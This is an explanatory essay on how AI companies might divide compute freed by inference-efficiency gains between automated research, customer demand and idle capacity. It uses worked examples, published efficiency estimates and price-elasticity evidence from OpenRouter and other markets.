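# Where AI efficiency gains go: more research, more customers or unused capacity

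## What is an AI efficiency gain, and where can the saved computing power go?

An AI efficiency gain is a reduction in the computing power an AI system needs to do the same task equally well. Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips in data centres. AI companies use it both to develop new models and to run existing ones for customers. When a gain lets the same chips do more work, the company can use the spare capacity for research, use it to serve more customers, or leave it unused. The choice interests forecasters of AI progress because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, and a company that puts its spare capacity into research can run more of these systems.

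A language model is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to predict text. During training, the computer works through a huge body of data, compares the model's predictions with what came next, and adjusts the numbers. Inference means running the trained model to produce output for customers or the company's own staff. Engineers measure training and inference in tokens, which are fragments of text, often a word or part of one.

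An older calculation by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, suggests that a year of OpenAI's inference and the training of a model used compute of the same order of magnitude. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Models of the time trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference.

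An instance is one running copy of a model working on a task, and a company can run thousands of instances of the same model at once. An AI agent is a model with tools and some freedom to act. For example, it can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again without a person prompting each step. Agents use a lot of tokens. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours.

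Chan and colleagues also distinguish efficiency from capability. An improvement counts as efficiency if a new system does what older systems did, about as well, with less compute or data, and as capability if the system does things older ones could not do or does the same things better. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, instead counts better work on the same task at the same compute as efficiency, and treats higher quality and lower compute use within a task as interchangeable.

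Training and inference can each become more efficient. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A gain in this efficiency lets a company train a better model on the same chips. A gain in inference efficiency lets the same chips run more copies of an existing model. Customers and AI researchers both use those copies, so the saved computing power could go to either group or both.

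### Compute, cost and price

People often call an AI task "cheaper" when it takes less computing power, when chips cost less to rent, or when the customer pays less. Only the first change is an efficiency gain. Suppose a task takes one chip-hour, the company rents chips at $2 an hour, and the customer pays $10. If new software halves the compute, the company's cost falls to $1 and half a chip-hour is freed, though the customer may still pay $10. If the chip's owner instead cuts the rent to $1 an hour, the company saves the same dollar but frees no chip time. If the company only drops its price to $5 to match a rival, the task still takes one chip-hour and costs $2 to run.

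The price of an AI service can differ greatly from its cost. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* covered figures that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published about its own service in March 2025. A ratio of 545 per cent means about $6.45 of revenue for each dollar of cost. The revenue was theoretical, and DeepSeek actually earned less, partly because the web version of its chatbot was free. Researchers still often infer efficiency from prices, because prices are the easiest thing for outsiders to observe, but they first have to account for other causes of price changes. Chan and colleagues note that better hardware explains part of the recent fall in the price of a given level of performance.

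Spending is also an imperfect guide to computation. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips spend more time waiting between runs, or tied up in failed jobs and debugging, during experiments than during a final training run. A dollar spent on experiments can therefore buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

### Following thirty units

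Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, where a unit is a fixed number of chips. It uses 40 units to serve customers and 60 for research. Of the research units, 8 run AI agents, 42 go to experiments (training and testing models to learn what works) and 10 go to the final training runs that produce released models. These numbers are invented but roughly plausible. The 8 units for agents, for example, are consistent with AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, in which the leading company spends 5 to 10 per cent of its compute on running its AI researchers.

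Now serving becomes four times as efficient. If customers ask for no more than before, they need 10 units, and 30 are free.

The company could give all 30 units to research agents, which would raise agent compute from 8 units to 38. The number of agents could grow by much more than that, because software that reduces the compute needed to serve customers may also reduce the compute needed to run agents. If the whole fourfold gain carries over, 38 units can do work that would previously have taken 152, or 19 times the original agent work. The company could use this gain to run more agents or to let each one reason for longer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that the more compute each copy requires, the fewer copies a company can run at the same time.

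Experiments grow by a smaller factor. Moving 30 units to them raises their budget from 42 to 72, enough for about 70 per cent more trials of the same size, or for longer and larger ones. More efficient inference does little to reduce the compute needed for ordinary training runs. It helps more with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes, because that process uses much of its compute on inference. Research may also speed up by less than the increase in compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a theoretical model of an AI lab, includes a case in which quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research. In that case, raising research compute from 60 units to 90 would speed research up by about 22 per cent.

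Customers could also use up the whole saving. Their original 40 units now do four times as much work, so use would have to quadruple before the saving disappears. Use can grow through more requests, longer answers, or a move to models that use more compute per answer. There may be a limit to how much compute customers can use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models this limit as the largest share of a company's compute that can serve customers, and in one version of the model customers cannot use the compute that research no longer needs.

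The company may not use some of the saved capacity itself. It can retire its oldest chips, let a lease lapse, leave chips running idle, or let another company use them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), SpaceX now rents out some of its data-centre capacity to tenants including Anthropic and Google. Renting out chips takes them away from the owner's research, and the tenant may well use them for its own.

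The last possibility is buying fewer new chips. Say the company had planned to double its stock next year by ordering 100 new units, but orders 70 after the efficiency gain. Outsiders could easily miss this, because its total compute still rises and every chip is busy. Fast growth makes it even harder to notice. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled during 2025, and at that pace a company with 100 units would add 30 in a little over two months. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they would make this decision when signing their next rental contract.

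A real company would probably see a mixture. Suppose customer use rises to two and a half times its old level. Customers then need 25 units, reabsorbing 15 of the 30 freed. The company moves 12 to research, and 3 stand idle. The reinvestment share is the fraction of freed compute that goes to research, here 12 out of 30, or 0.4. It counts only compute that research would not have received without the efficiency gain, so if research had been due to receive 12 more units anyway, the share would be zero.

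### Direct and indirect reinvestment

Those 12 units are direct reinvestment, because chips that used to serve customers now do research. One developer can move the same hardware between the two jobs within a day. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's account of its own service, in which the company serves users on all its machines during the busy daytime hours and switches some of them to research and training at night. Low demand, rather than an efficiency gain, frees those machines, so the example doesn't show how DeepSeek would divide a lasting saving.

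Indirect reinvestment happens through revenue. The 15 units that customers reabsorbed are not used for research, but the company may earn money from them that later buys research compute. How much it earns depends on price, which is one reason to distinguish price from compute. If the company had to cut its price by 60 per cent to bring in two and a half times the use, its revenue is unchanged and it has nothing extra to invest. If it had to cut the price by only 30 per cent, revenue rises by 75 per cent. The company might then spend the extra money on research chips, salaries or more capacity for customers.

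In Cunningham and colleagues' account of AI progress, more capable AI raises a firm's revenue, which lets the firm buy more chips and data. They describe this effect as "self-evidently already occurring". Epoch AI's GATE model has a similar loop for the whole economy, where automation raises output and the extra output pays for further investment in AI. Turning revenue into working chips takes time, so a company can give most of a saving to customers this year and still do more research later as a result.

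### What forecasters assume about the saving

Many models of AI progress contain a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve the software and better software enlarges the AI workforce. In Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the number of AI copies that a company can run is

N = A × K / c

where A is the quality of its algorithms, K its inference compute and c the compute that one copy requires. Quadruple A and the number of copies quadruples. A footnote concedes that the formula gives all inference compute to AI research, and offers a repair, which is to divide c by the share of inference compute that research really gets. If s stands for that share, the number of research copies becomes s × A × K / c, and everything turns on what happens to s when A rises.

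In the 100-unit company, the same fourfold gain can have very different effects on the number of agents, depending on how the company divides the freed compute. Customers and agents together use 48 units of inference compute, and agents have 8 of them, so s is one sixth. If the gain applies to both, the agents' old workload needs 2 units instead of 8. That frees 6 units, in addition to the 30 freed from serving customers, for a total of 36. If the company gives all 36 to customers, the number of agents stays the same. If agents keep one sixth of inference compute, their number quadruples, and the reinvestment share is also one sixth (6 units out of 36). If agents get all 36, there are 19 times as many.

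Forecasters have mostly picked the middle case, some more openly than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) states that research keeps a roughly constant fraction of inference compute, and that growth in compute goes into running more instances instead of giving each one more compute. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the research group Forethought simulates progress after AI has automated AI research. Its model makes the supply of AI research labour proportional to the level of software and holds compute for experiments constant. Chan and colleagues do much the same in their supplement, where greater inference efficiency lets a developer run proportionally more automated researchers.

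A constant share is a reasonable starting assumption about what companies do, but it affects headline numbers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, that is equivalent to a workforce of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, provided that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. The calculation uses all of OpenAI's inference compute, including the part that now serves customers. With one sixth of it, the central figure would be a little over 3 million.

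Tadepalli likens efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. His model has a fixed stock of compute, used only to run those researchers, and he leaves the question of how compute is divided among different uses to future research. Ryan Greenblatt, reviewing GATE, said that it did not appear to discuss how much compute goes to research experiments rather than to training and inference. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* divides all compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In its main scenario, 50 per cent goes to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers.

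## How much computing power does cheaper inference save?

Software improvements probably make inference about three times as efficient each year, enough to free two thirds of the compute used by a fixed workload. That estimate is uncertain. Published rates range from under 2× to 900× a year, and most of them measure prices, which also depend on profit margins and chip costs. The source of the saving matters for research because some techniques also reduce the compute needed for training, while others help only when a finished model runs.

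### Getting more from the same model

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip fetches the model's numbers, or weights, from memory and does arithmetic with them. When the chip serves a single user, the fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic. For example, if a model has 100 gigabytes of weights and the chip reads 5,000 gigabytes a second, fetching the weights takes 20 milliseconds. If the arithmetic for one token takes a tenth of a millisecond, the chip's arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

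Batching fills the idle time. The chip fetches the weights once and uses them for many users' next tokens, so with 100 users it can produce 100 tokens in roughly the same 20 milliseconds. Chips produce the most when they serve many users at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*, but each user then waits longer for each token. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 GB300 vs H200* measured this trade-off on Nvidia's GB300 chip. Reducing each user's speed from 274 to 152 tokens a second increased the number of tokens a chip handled each second from about 3,600 to about 15,700, and cut the cost per million tokens from $0.18 to $0.04. Ordinary training gains nothing new from batching, because the training text already exists and the chips can process thousands of its tokens at once.

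Caching stores a model's intermediate results for text it has already read, so that it processes only what is new. An AI agent sends its whole history, including instructions, files and earlier results, back to the model at every step, and without a cache the model would process all of it again each time. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured coding agents and found that 90 to 94 per cent of tokens were cached input, but that these accounted for only 27 to 38 per cent of spending at the list prices of the Kimi K3 model. Those figures imply that a cached token cost about a tenth as much as a fresh one. At the low-effort setting, charging full price for the cached tokens would have made the bill about 3.4 times as large.

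Caching saves computing power but takes up memory. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* describes how operators have to send each conversation to the machine that holds its history, or move the stored results between machines, and shift long histories to slower memory when fast memory fills up. Caching does little for ordinary training because the weights change after every step, which makes stored results out of date.

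In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, and with a suitable checking rule the quality of the text doesn't change. If each pass yields three tokens on average, the chip fetches the large model's weights a third as often. The chip also does arithmetic on rejected guesses, so the technique saves the most computing power when the chip has spare arithmetic capacity. On a chip already busy with a large batch, it may speed up answers without freeing much capacity. It doesn't help ordinary training, where the text is already given.

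Lower precision means storing each number with fewer bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the time needed to fetch the weights, and chips with the right circuits also do 4-bit arithmetic faster. Training benefits less because it makes many tiny changes to the weights, which coarse rounding can erase. Developers can still do much of the arithmetic at low precision while keeping a higher-precision copy of the weights, so part of the saving extends to experiments and final training runs.

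Software improvements alone can save a lot of computing power. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports that Nvidia claimed 2.7 times the output from the same hardware on the model DeepSeek-R1, six months after its first submission to an industry benchmark. With that gain, the same workload would need 63 per cent fewer chips. This is a vendor's own result, and the first submission may have lacked easy improvements, so a company that already runs well-tuned software should expect less.

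### Smaller models and newer chips

A sparse model, usually called a mixture of experts, divides much of its network into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. If it uses 40 billion of its 800 billion weights for each token, it needs a twentieth of the arithmetic of a conventional, or dense, model of the same total size. A dense model of equal ability would have fewer than 800 billion weights, so the real saving is less than twentyfold. The sparse model must also keep all 800 billion weights in memory. Experiments and final training runs need less computing power too, because training also sends each token through only a few blocks.

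The advantage of sparse models depends on how capable the model has to be. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared models by what it costs to run them on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Among models with publicly available weights, sparse ones were often the best value at higher scores, while dense ones were cheaper at the lowest scores. The sparse models also tended to be newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

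Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Each use of the small model takes less compute, but the company first has to train the large model, generate examples with it and train the small one on them. With heavy use, the small model can save more compute than these steps required. Researchers can also save compute by running their agents or tests on the small model, but distillation doesn't reduce the compute needed to train the large one.

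Better chips reduce the chip-hours a task needs without reducing the number of operations. They don't free up any of the company's existing hardware, because the extra capacity comes from buying or renting new chips. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index measures what those chips add. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) covers the usual count of operations per second as well as memory and communication between chips, which often limit how many agents a chip can serve.

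Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the agentic inference capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold (90 per cent range 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their compute capacity, measured by peak 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold. The inference estimate assumes agents with 262,000 tokens of cached history that add about 1,000 new tokens per request. On this measure, a GB300 does the work of eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips, although its lead in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. In a check on Kimi K3, the GB300's throughput was about half what this measure predicted. The Russian technology site iXBT gives further details of the capacity estimates in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

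An average unit of peak compute can now support about 1.8 times as much agent work (4.6 divided by 2.6). A forecaster who counts only operations would miss this increase. Ordinary training depends more on arithmetic, so the capacity available for it probably grew by closer to 2.6 times. The gains may also slow down, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next platform to have about 2.2 times the GB300's inference capacity per chip, compared with eight times for the last step.

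Other tests give different ratios. NVIDIA claims that the GB300 system supports up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200. Its test used much shorter requests, averaging about 27,000 tokens, and compared the systems by electricity use rather than by number of chips. NVIDIA credits low-precision arithmetic, the links between 72 chips, and software that spreads a sparse model across them. Gains of this kind are hard to divide between hardware and software.

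### Why reinforcement learning also benefits

In reinforcement learning, the model's practice attempts are inference, and a hard task may need many attempts of thousands of tokens each. The rest of the compute goes to adjusting the weights so that successful attempts become more likely.

Suppose a reinforcement learning run uses 80 units of compute to generate attempts and 20 to adjust the weights. If inference becomes four times as efficient, generating the attempts takes 20 units and the whole run takes 40 instead of 100.

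Batching, caching and speculative decoding all help when a model is trained on attempts at solving problems. With caching, the model can process a problem once and reuse the stored results across many attempts, until its weights change. Distillation is harder to use because the model being trained normally has to generate its own attempts. Low precision also requires care, because rounding can make the copy of the model that generates the attempts behave slightly differently from the copy that learns from them.

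Testing new models also consists mostly of inference. Gundlach and colleagues point out that expensive tests slow research, because developers need feedback on each change. Cheaper inference can therefore reduce the experiment budget as well as the agent budget, particularly for a company that spends heavily on reinforcement learning.

### What the measurements find

The published estimates differ in what they measure. Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens a model used on a whole benchmark by the lowest available price, then tracked the cost of a given score over time. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 21,024 list prices and adjusted it for the models' capability. Zhu also cites a newer Epoch AI estimate,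 by Emberson and Roodman, of the cost of completing tasks.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cost of a fixed level of performance | From 2023 | 9× to 900× |
| Emberson and Roodman, cited by Zhu | Cheapest way to reach a given level of performance | Since 2023 | About 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a whole benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5× to 10× |
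| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted | The same for open-weight models, after removing chip prices | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 3× |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.7× |
| Zhu, same models | List price per token of models already on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | About 1.07× |

The highest figures come from particular levels of performance and include the early years of the market. Gundlach and colleagues give the inclusion of those years as one reason their own estimate is lower. They also count all the tokens a model uses, including the long chains of intermediate steps that newer reasoning models write before they answer. Even within their data, the price fell 31× a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7× a year for the lowest.

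Zhu's figure is lower partly because it tracks the whole market, where costs fall more slowly than they do for a user who always switches to the best bargain. That can't explain the whole difference, because even the lowest price in Zhu's data fell only about 1.6× a year among models above the January 2025 median of capability. The period also matters, since the index fell only in 2025 and showed no decline from January to July 2026. The result also depends on how the index measures capability, with other methods giving 1.4× to 2.4× a year.

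Zhu found no reliable decline in the cost per completed task. This is weak evidence that costs have stopped falling, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to all the earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman identified as the cheapest at their level. Zhu withdrew an earlier version's per-task result for lack of support.

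Gundlach and colleagues' adjusted estimate comes closest to measuring an efficiency gain. It uses models whose weights are public, which any company can run, so competition should keep their prices near the cost of running them. Removing the fall in chip prices leaves a gain of about 3.2× a year on GPQA and 3.3× on a mathematics test. The chip adjustment looks slightly too large. They assume that costs fall 30 per cent a year, but the Epoch AI estimate they rely on is a 30 per cent rise in performance per dollar, which lowers cost by only 23 per cent. Correcting this would raise the rate to about 3.5×.

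A bigger problem is that the 3.2× rate covers only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the adjusted GPQA estimate fell to 0.85× (range 0.4× to 1.7×), which means costs rose slightly. A company could plausibly achieve the higher rate if it adopts each improvement quickly, but it may get much less if it keeps an older model in service.

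### When a task uses more tokens

The saving from a lower cost per token can disappear when a task takes more tokens. Suppose the cost of a million output tokens falls from $10 to $2, while the model's answer to the same question grows from 20,000 tokens to 100,000. Both answers cost 20 cents. If the longer answer is no better, the task has become no more efficient. If it is better, the company has used the saving to improve quality, and could recover some of it by limiting how much the model reasons.

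Estimates of savings also have to include failed attempts. On one software task in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, agents working from the original problem description succeeded 47 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort and 99 per cent at high effort. If a low-effort attempt cost half as much as a high-effort one, each success would cost about the same at either level.

Token use can also fall while the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* compares two OpenAI models that scored about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell more than eightfold but the cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled even though the work became cheaper.

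For the best available models, the extra computation can outweigh the savings from efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best available model through a benchmark became 3× to 18× more expensive each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. The estimate is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, but it suggests that a developer whose customers always move to its newest model could make large efficiency gains and still have no spare chips.

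An agent's token count is only a rough guide to the compute it uses. According to *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output. Reading a million cached tokens therefore costs as much as writing 20,000 new ones. An agent that rereads a long history can double its token count with a much smaller rise in cost.

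### Why a price cut is poor evidence

Competition and cheaper chips account for much of the recent fall in inference prices. On the mathematics test, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score fell 11.7× a year across all models but only 4.7× among open-weight ones. They attribute the difference, a factor of about 2.5, to stronger competition. Cheaper chips account for another factor of about 1.4, and they attribute the remaining 3.3× to better algorithms. Treating the whole price fall as an efficiency gain would therefore overstate that gain by a factor of about 3.5.

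It is just as easy to underestimate savings by looking at list prices. Developers rarely change a model's price after launch, so a saving made after launch would rarely show in the list price. Among 203 models that Zhu could follow from July to August 2026, the median price change was zero. Savings don't show clearly in the prices of new models either. In Zhu's data, the average list price of the models on sale rose about 7 per cent a year, even though the price of a given capability fell.

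List prices also leave out private discounts for large customers, and one model can have several prices at once. Zhu found a model that launched with a discounted price from its developer, another price recorded by an aggregator and others from resellers. In SemiAnalysis' measurements, a provider could cut its cost per token by more than three quarters, with the same model and chips, by serving users more slowly. A lower price might therefore reflect slower service.

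### Which figure to use

The best measure would be a developer's own record of chip-hours per completed task, including failed attempts and holding quality, speed and chip type constant. Without such records, a forecaster should start from an inference efficiency gain of about 3× a year. Tadepalli similarly gives Gundlach and colleagues' 3.2× figure half the weight in his estimate of efficiency progress and divides the rest among three other measures. The forecast should also include the 90 per cent range around the 3.2× figure, from 1.5× to 6.8×.

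Training efficiency needs a separate estimate because gains there don't free the chips that serve customers, even though the two rates happen to be close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 3× figure with Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of roughly 2.8× a year. The 4.6-fold rise in inference capacity should also be forecast separately because it comes mostly from new hardware.

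If a company uses 40 units of compute to serve customers, a 3.2× efficiency gain cuts the requirement to 12.5 units and frees 27.5. Given the uncertainty in the gain, the freed compute could be anywhere from 14 to 34 units. A forecaster who used the 11.7× fall in price instead would estimate about 37 freed units, only a third more than the central estimate. The error grows if those units run AI researchers, because the forecaster would also assume that each AI researcher had become 11.7 times as efficient. The forecaster would then conclude that the freed compute could do as much research as 428 units did before the gain, when the better estimate is 88.

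## How much of the saving does customer demand absorb?

A threefold efficiency gain frees two thirds of a company's serving compute only if customers ask for the same amount of work as before. They will probably ask for more if the company lowers its price. Available estimates suggest that, over a few months, total use grows by less than the price falls, which leaves some compute free. But in 2026 some of the largest developers had more demand than they could serve, and a company in that position can sell freed capacity without lowering its price.

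### Coal and the rebound effect

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) describes two opposing effects. A more efficient engine burns less coal for the same work, but it also makes the work cheaper, so people buy more factory goods and transport, and engines do more work to provide them. In Jevons's Britain, the added demand outweighed the saving, and total coal use rose.

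Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound effect. Suppose a better engine would save 100 tonnes of coal a year if its owners used it as much as the old one. If they run it more and burn an extra 30 tonnes, the rebound is partial and cancels 30 per cent of the saving. If they burn an extra 130 tonnes, total use rises by 30 tonnes, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox.

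Around 1980 the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes separately revived the argument for modern energy policy. In 1992 Harry Saunders gave their idea its standard theoretical form, the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate. Hull and Sattath note that he identified conditions under which better efficiency can raise total energy use. This doesn't mean it always does, and economists have argued ever since about how often the conditions hold.

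### A rule for AI services

The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose a company's efficiency rises by a factor of g and its price falls by the same factor. If ε is the same at every price, customers buy g^ε times as much work. Each task takes 1/g of the compute it used to take, so serving compute changes by a factor of

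g^ε × 1/g = g^(ε − 1)

With a fourfold gain, serving compute halves if ε is 0.5, stays level if ε is 1 and doubles if ε is 1.5. The example company starts with 40 units serving customers, so it would need 20, 40 or 80 units at those elasticities. At 0.5, extra demand uses 10 of the 30 units that the gain would otherwise have freed, a rebound of one third. At 1.5, serving needs 40 more units than before, and the company has to buy them, take them from research or limit what customers can use.

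Applying one elasticity to a very large gain is risky. Hull and Sattath give an example of a straight-line demand curve on which customers use 1 unit of work at the starting price and would use 4 if the work were free, so elasticity at the starting price is 3. A 25 per cent efficiency gain would raise compute use by 28 per cent, as the Jevons paradox suggests, but a fourfold gain would reduce it by 19 per cent, because customers run out of work they want done. If elasticity stayed at 3, the fourfold gain would instead increase compute use sixteenfold.

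### When only part of the saving reaches the price

A company can keep some of a saving as profit. Let the price fall by a factor of g^θ, where θ is 0 if the price doesn't change and 1 if customers get the full saving. Serving compute is then multiplied by g^(θε − 1). The table shows how many units the example company needs after a fourfold gain.

| Elasticity (ε) | Price unchanged (θ = 0) | Price halves (θ = 0.5) | Price falls to a quarter (θ = 1) |
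|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 28 | 80 |

If the price only halves, even an elasticity of 1.5 leaves the company with 12 spare units. Serving would take more compute than it did before the gain only if elasticity exceeded 2.

Companies don't pass on savings evenly across models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced price cuts of 80 per cent for Luna, the cheapest model, and 20 per cent for the mid-range Terra. The price of Sol, the most capable, stayed the same, although OpenAI said that improvements to low-level code had helped cut the cost of serving it by 20 per cent. Sol's customers also got a new fast mode at twice the standard price. θ was therefore zero for Sol, and the saving would free compute unless demand grew for some other reason.

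Prices can also fall by more than costs. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, so the Luna cut may partly reflect competition. If efficiency triples while the price falls sixfold, serving compute rises whenever elasticity is above about 0.6. A developer can cut prices faster than costs only for a while, because each such cut shrinks its profit margin.

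The price of inference may be a small part of what a task costs the customer. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) warns against treating the Jevons paradox as a law, partly because integrating and reviewing AI output can cost more than producing it. Suppose an answer costs $1 and an employee spends $9 worth of time checking it. If a 75 per cent cut in compute per answer lowers the price to 25 cents, the total cost falls from $10 to $9.25. Even if the customer's demand has an elasticity of 1.5 with respect to total cost, use rises by only 12 per cent. The compute needed to serve this customer then falls by 72 per cent, close to the 75 per cent it would have fallen if use had not risen.

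### Measuring the response to price

Much of the evidence on demand for AI comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Simple comparisons of price and use can mislead, because better models cost more and also attract more customers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by studying open-weight models that several companies host at different prices. Every host offers the same model, so differences in model quality can't explain why one host sells more.

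The data have 32,539 observations, each for one host's sales of one model on one day. Without correcting for quality, the estimated elasticity was 0.55. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also allows for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, was 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5. If the whole market responded that way, a fourfold efficiency gain passed on fully in lower prices could leave serving compute between about a third lower and twice as high.

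Demand across the whole market almost certainly responds less to price than demand for a single host does. When one host cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 11 per cent more, many of the extra tokens may come from other hosts of the same model or from users of other models. If every host cut its price together, none could gain customers this way. Demirer and colleagues therefore read an estimate close to one as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They also note that OpenRouter's software often picks the host, partly by price, so some of the measured response may come from the software's rules instead of customers' decisions.

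*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, gives a newer estimate that includes closed models. Lisk grouped models by developer and type, such as flagship or low-cost, and followed 20 of these groups from August 2025 to February 2026. The average elasticity for a group was 0.78, but it rose to 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the market outside OpenRouter, so the true figure could be above or below one. Customers who switched models usually stayed within open models or within closed ones.

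Lisk's results also show how much switching between models can matter. If one group of models becomes 1 per cent cheaper, its use rises by 0.78 per cent on average. If every group becomes 1 per cent cheaper, Lisk's demand model implies that total use on OpenRouter rises by only about 0.1 per cent. (This is the price coefficient, 0.211, multiplied by the half of the market that Lisk assumes is outside OpenRouter.) The 0.1 figure isn't suitable for direct use in a forecast, because the method attributes growth shared by all models to causes other than price. But the gap between the two figures does suggest that the elasticity for a single product is a poor guide to the elasticity for the whole market.

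Older studies of rented cloud computers also give mixed results. Hull and Sattath cite an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's service in 2013 and more recent estimates of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5. The studies used different methods, so the lower recent figures don't prove that demand became less sensitive to price. For AI, *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a higher elasticity of 1.42, but this comes from a simulation in which the price halves rather than from measured demand. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts an elasticity above one for AI demand, based on the general argument that lower prices make new uses worthwhile.

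### A large discount in July 2026

The price changes in those studies were mostly small, but OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a much larger one. From 27 July to 14 August 2026, customers could buy Terra and Luna through the marketplace at a discount. For most of that time, the discount and OpenAI's own price cuts together made Terra 60 per cent cheaper and Luna 90 per cent cheaper. Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and that of Luna 13.8-fold. Use of Sol, which launched on the same day as the other two but stayed at full price, rose only 1.1-fold, so novelty probably doesn't explain the jump.

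These figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. They apply to two products when most rivals were not offering the same discount. The temporary discount, 50 per cent on top of OpenAI's own price cuts, also applied to purchases through OpenRouter, so OpenAI's direct customers had a reason to buy there instead. If they switched, their tokens would count as growth on OpenRouter even if OpenAI served no more work overall.

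Terra and Luna's share of all tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. OpenRouter attributes about three quarters of that gain to competitors, but shares alone can't show whether customers switched. If a market began with 100 tokens, and use of Terra and Luna rose from 0.7 tokens to 8.4 while each competitor's use stayed the same, at 99.3 in total, the two models' share would still rise to 7.8 per cent and every competitor's share would fall. In fact, use of most other developers' models rose during the discount.

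Spending figures suggest a weaker response among companies that already use a lot of AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform. The top 1 per cent of spenders on AI cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August 2026. From the start of that month to early September, the average price that Ramp's customers paid per token fell by 38 per cent for OpenAI and 22 per cent for Anthropic. If the heaviest spenders saw similar price falls, their use grew too little to offset them, which points to an elasticity below one. The evidence is weak, though, because companies were steering employees towards cheaper models at the time, which lowers the average price even if no developer changes its prices.

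### Why the response may grow over time

A developer can switch to a cheaper host in a day, but a company that wants to automate part of its business takes longer because it has to choose a task, build the software, check the results and persuade its staff to use it. Demirer and colleagues measured daily responses, and they say their results don't rule out a Jevons effect over several years.

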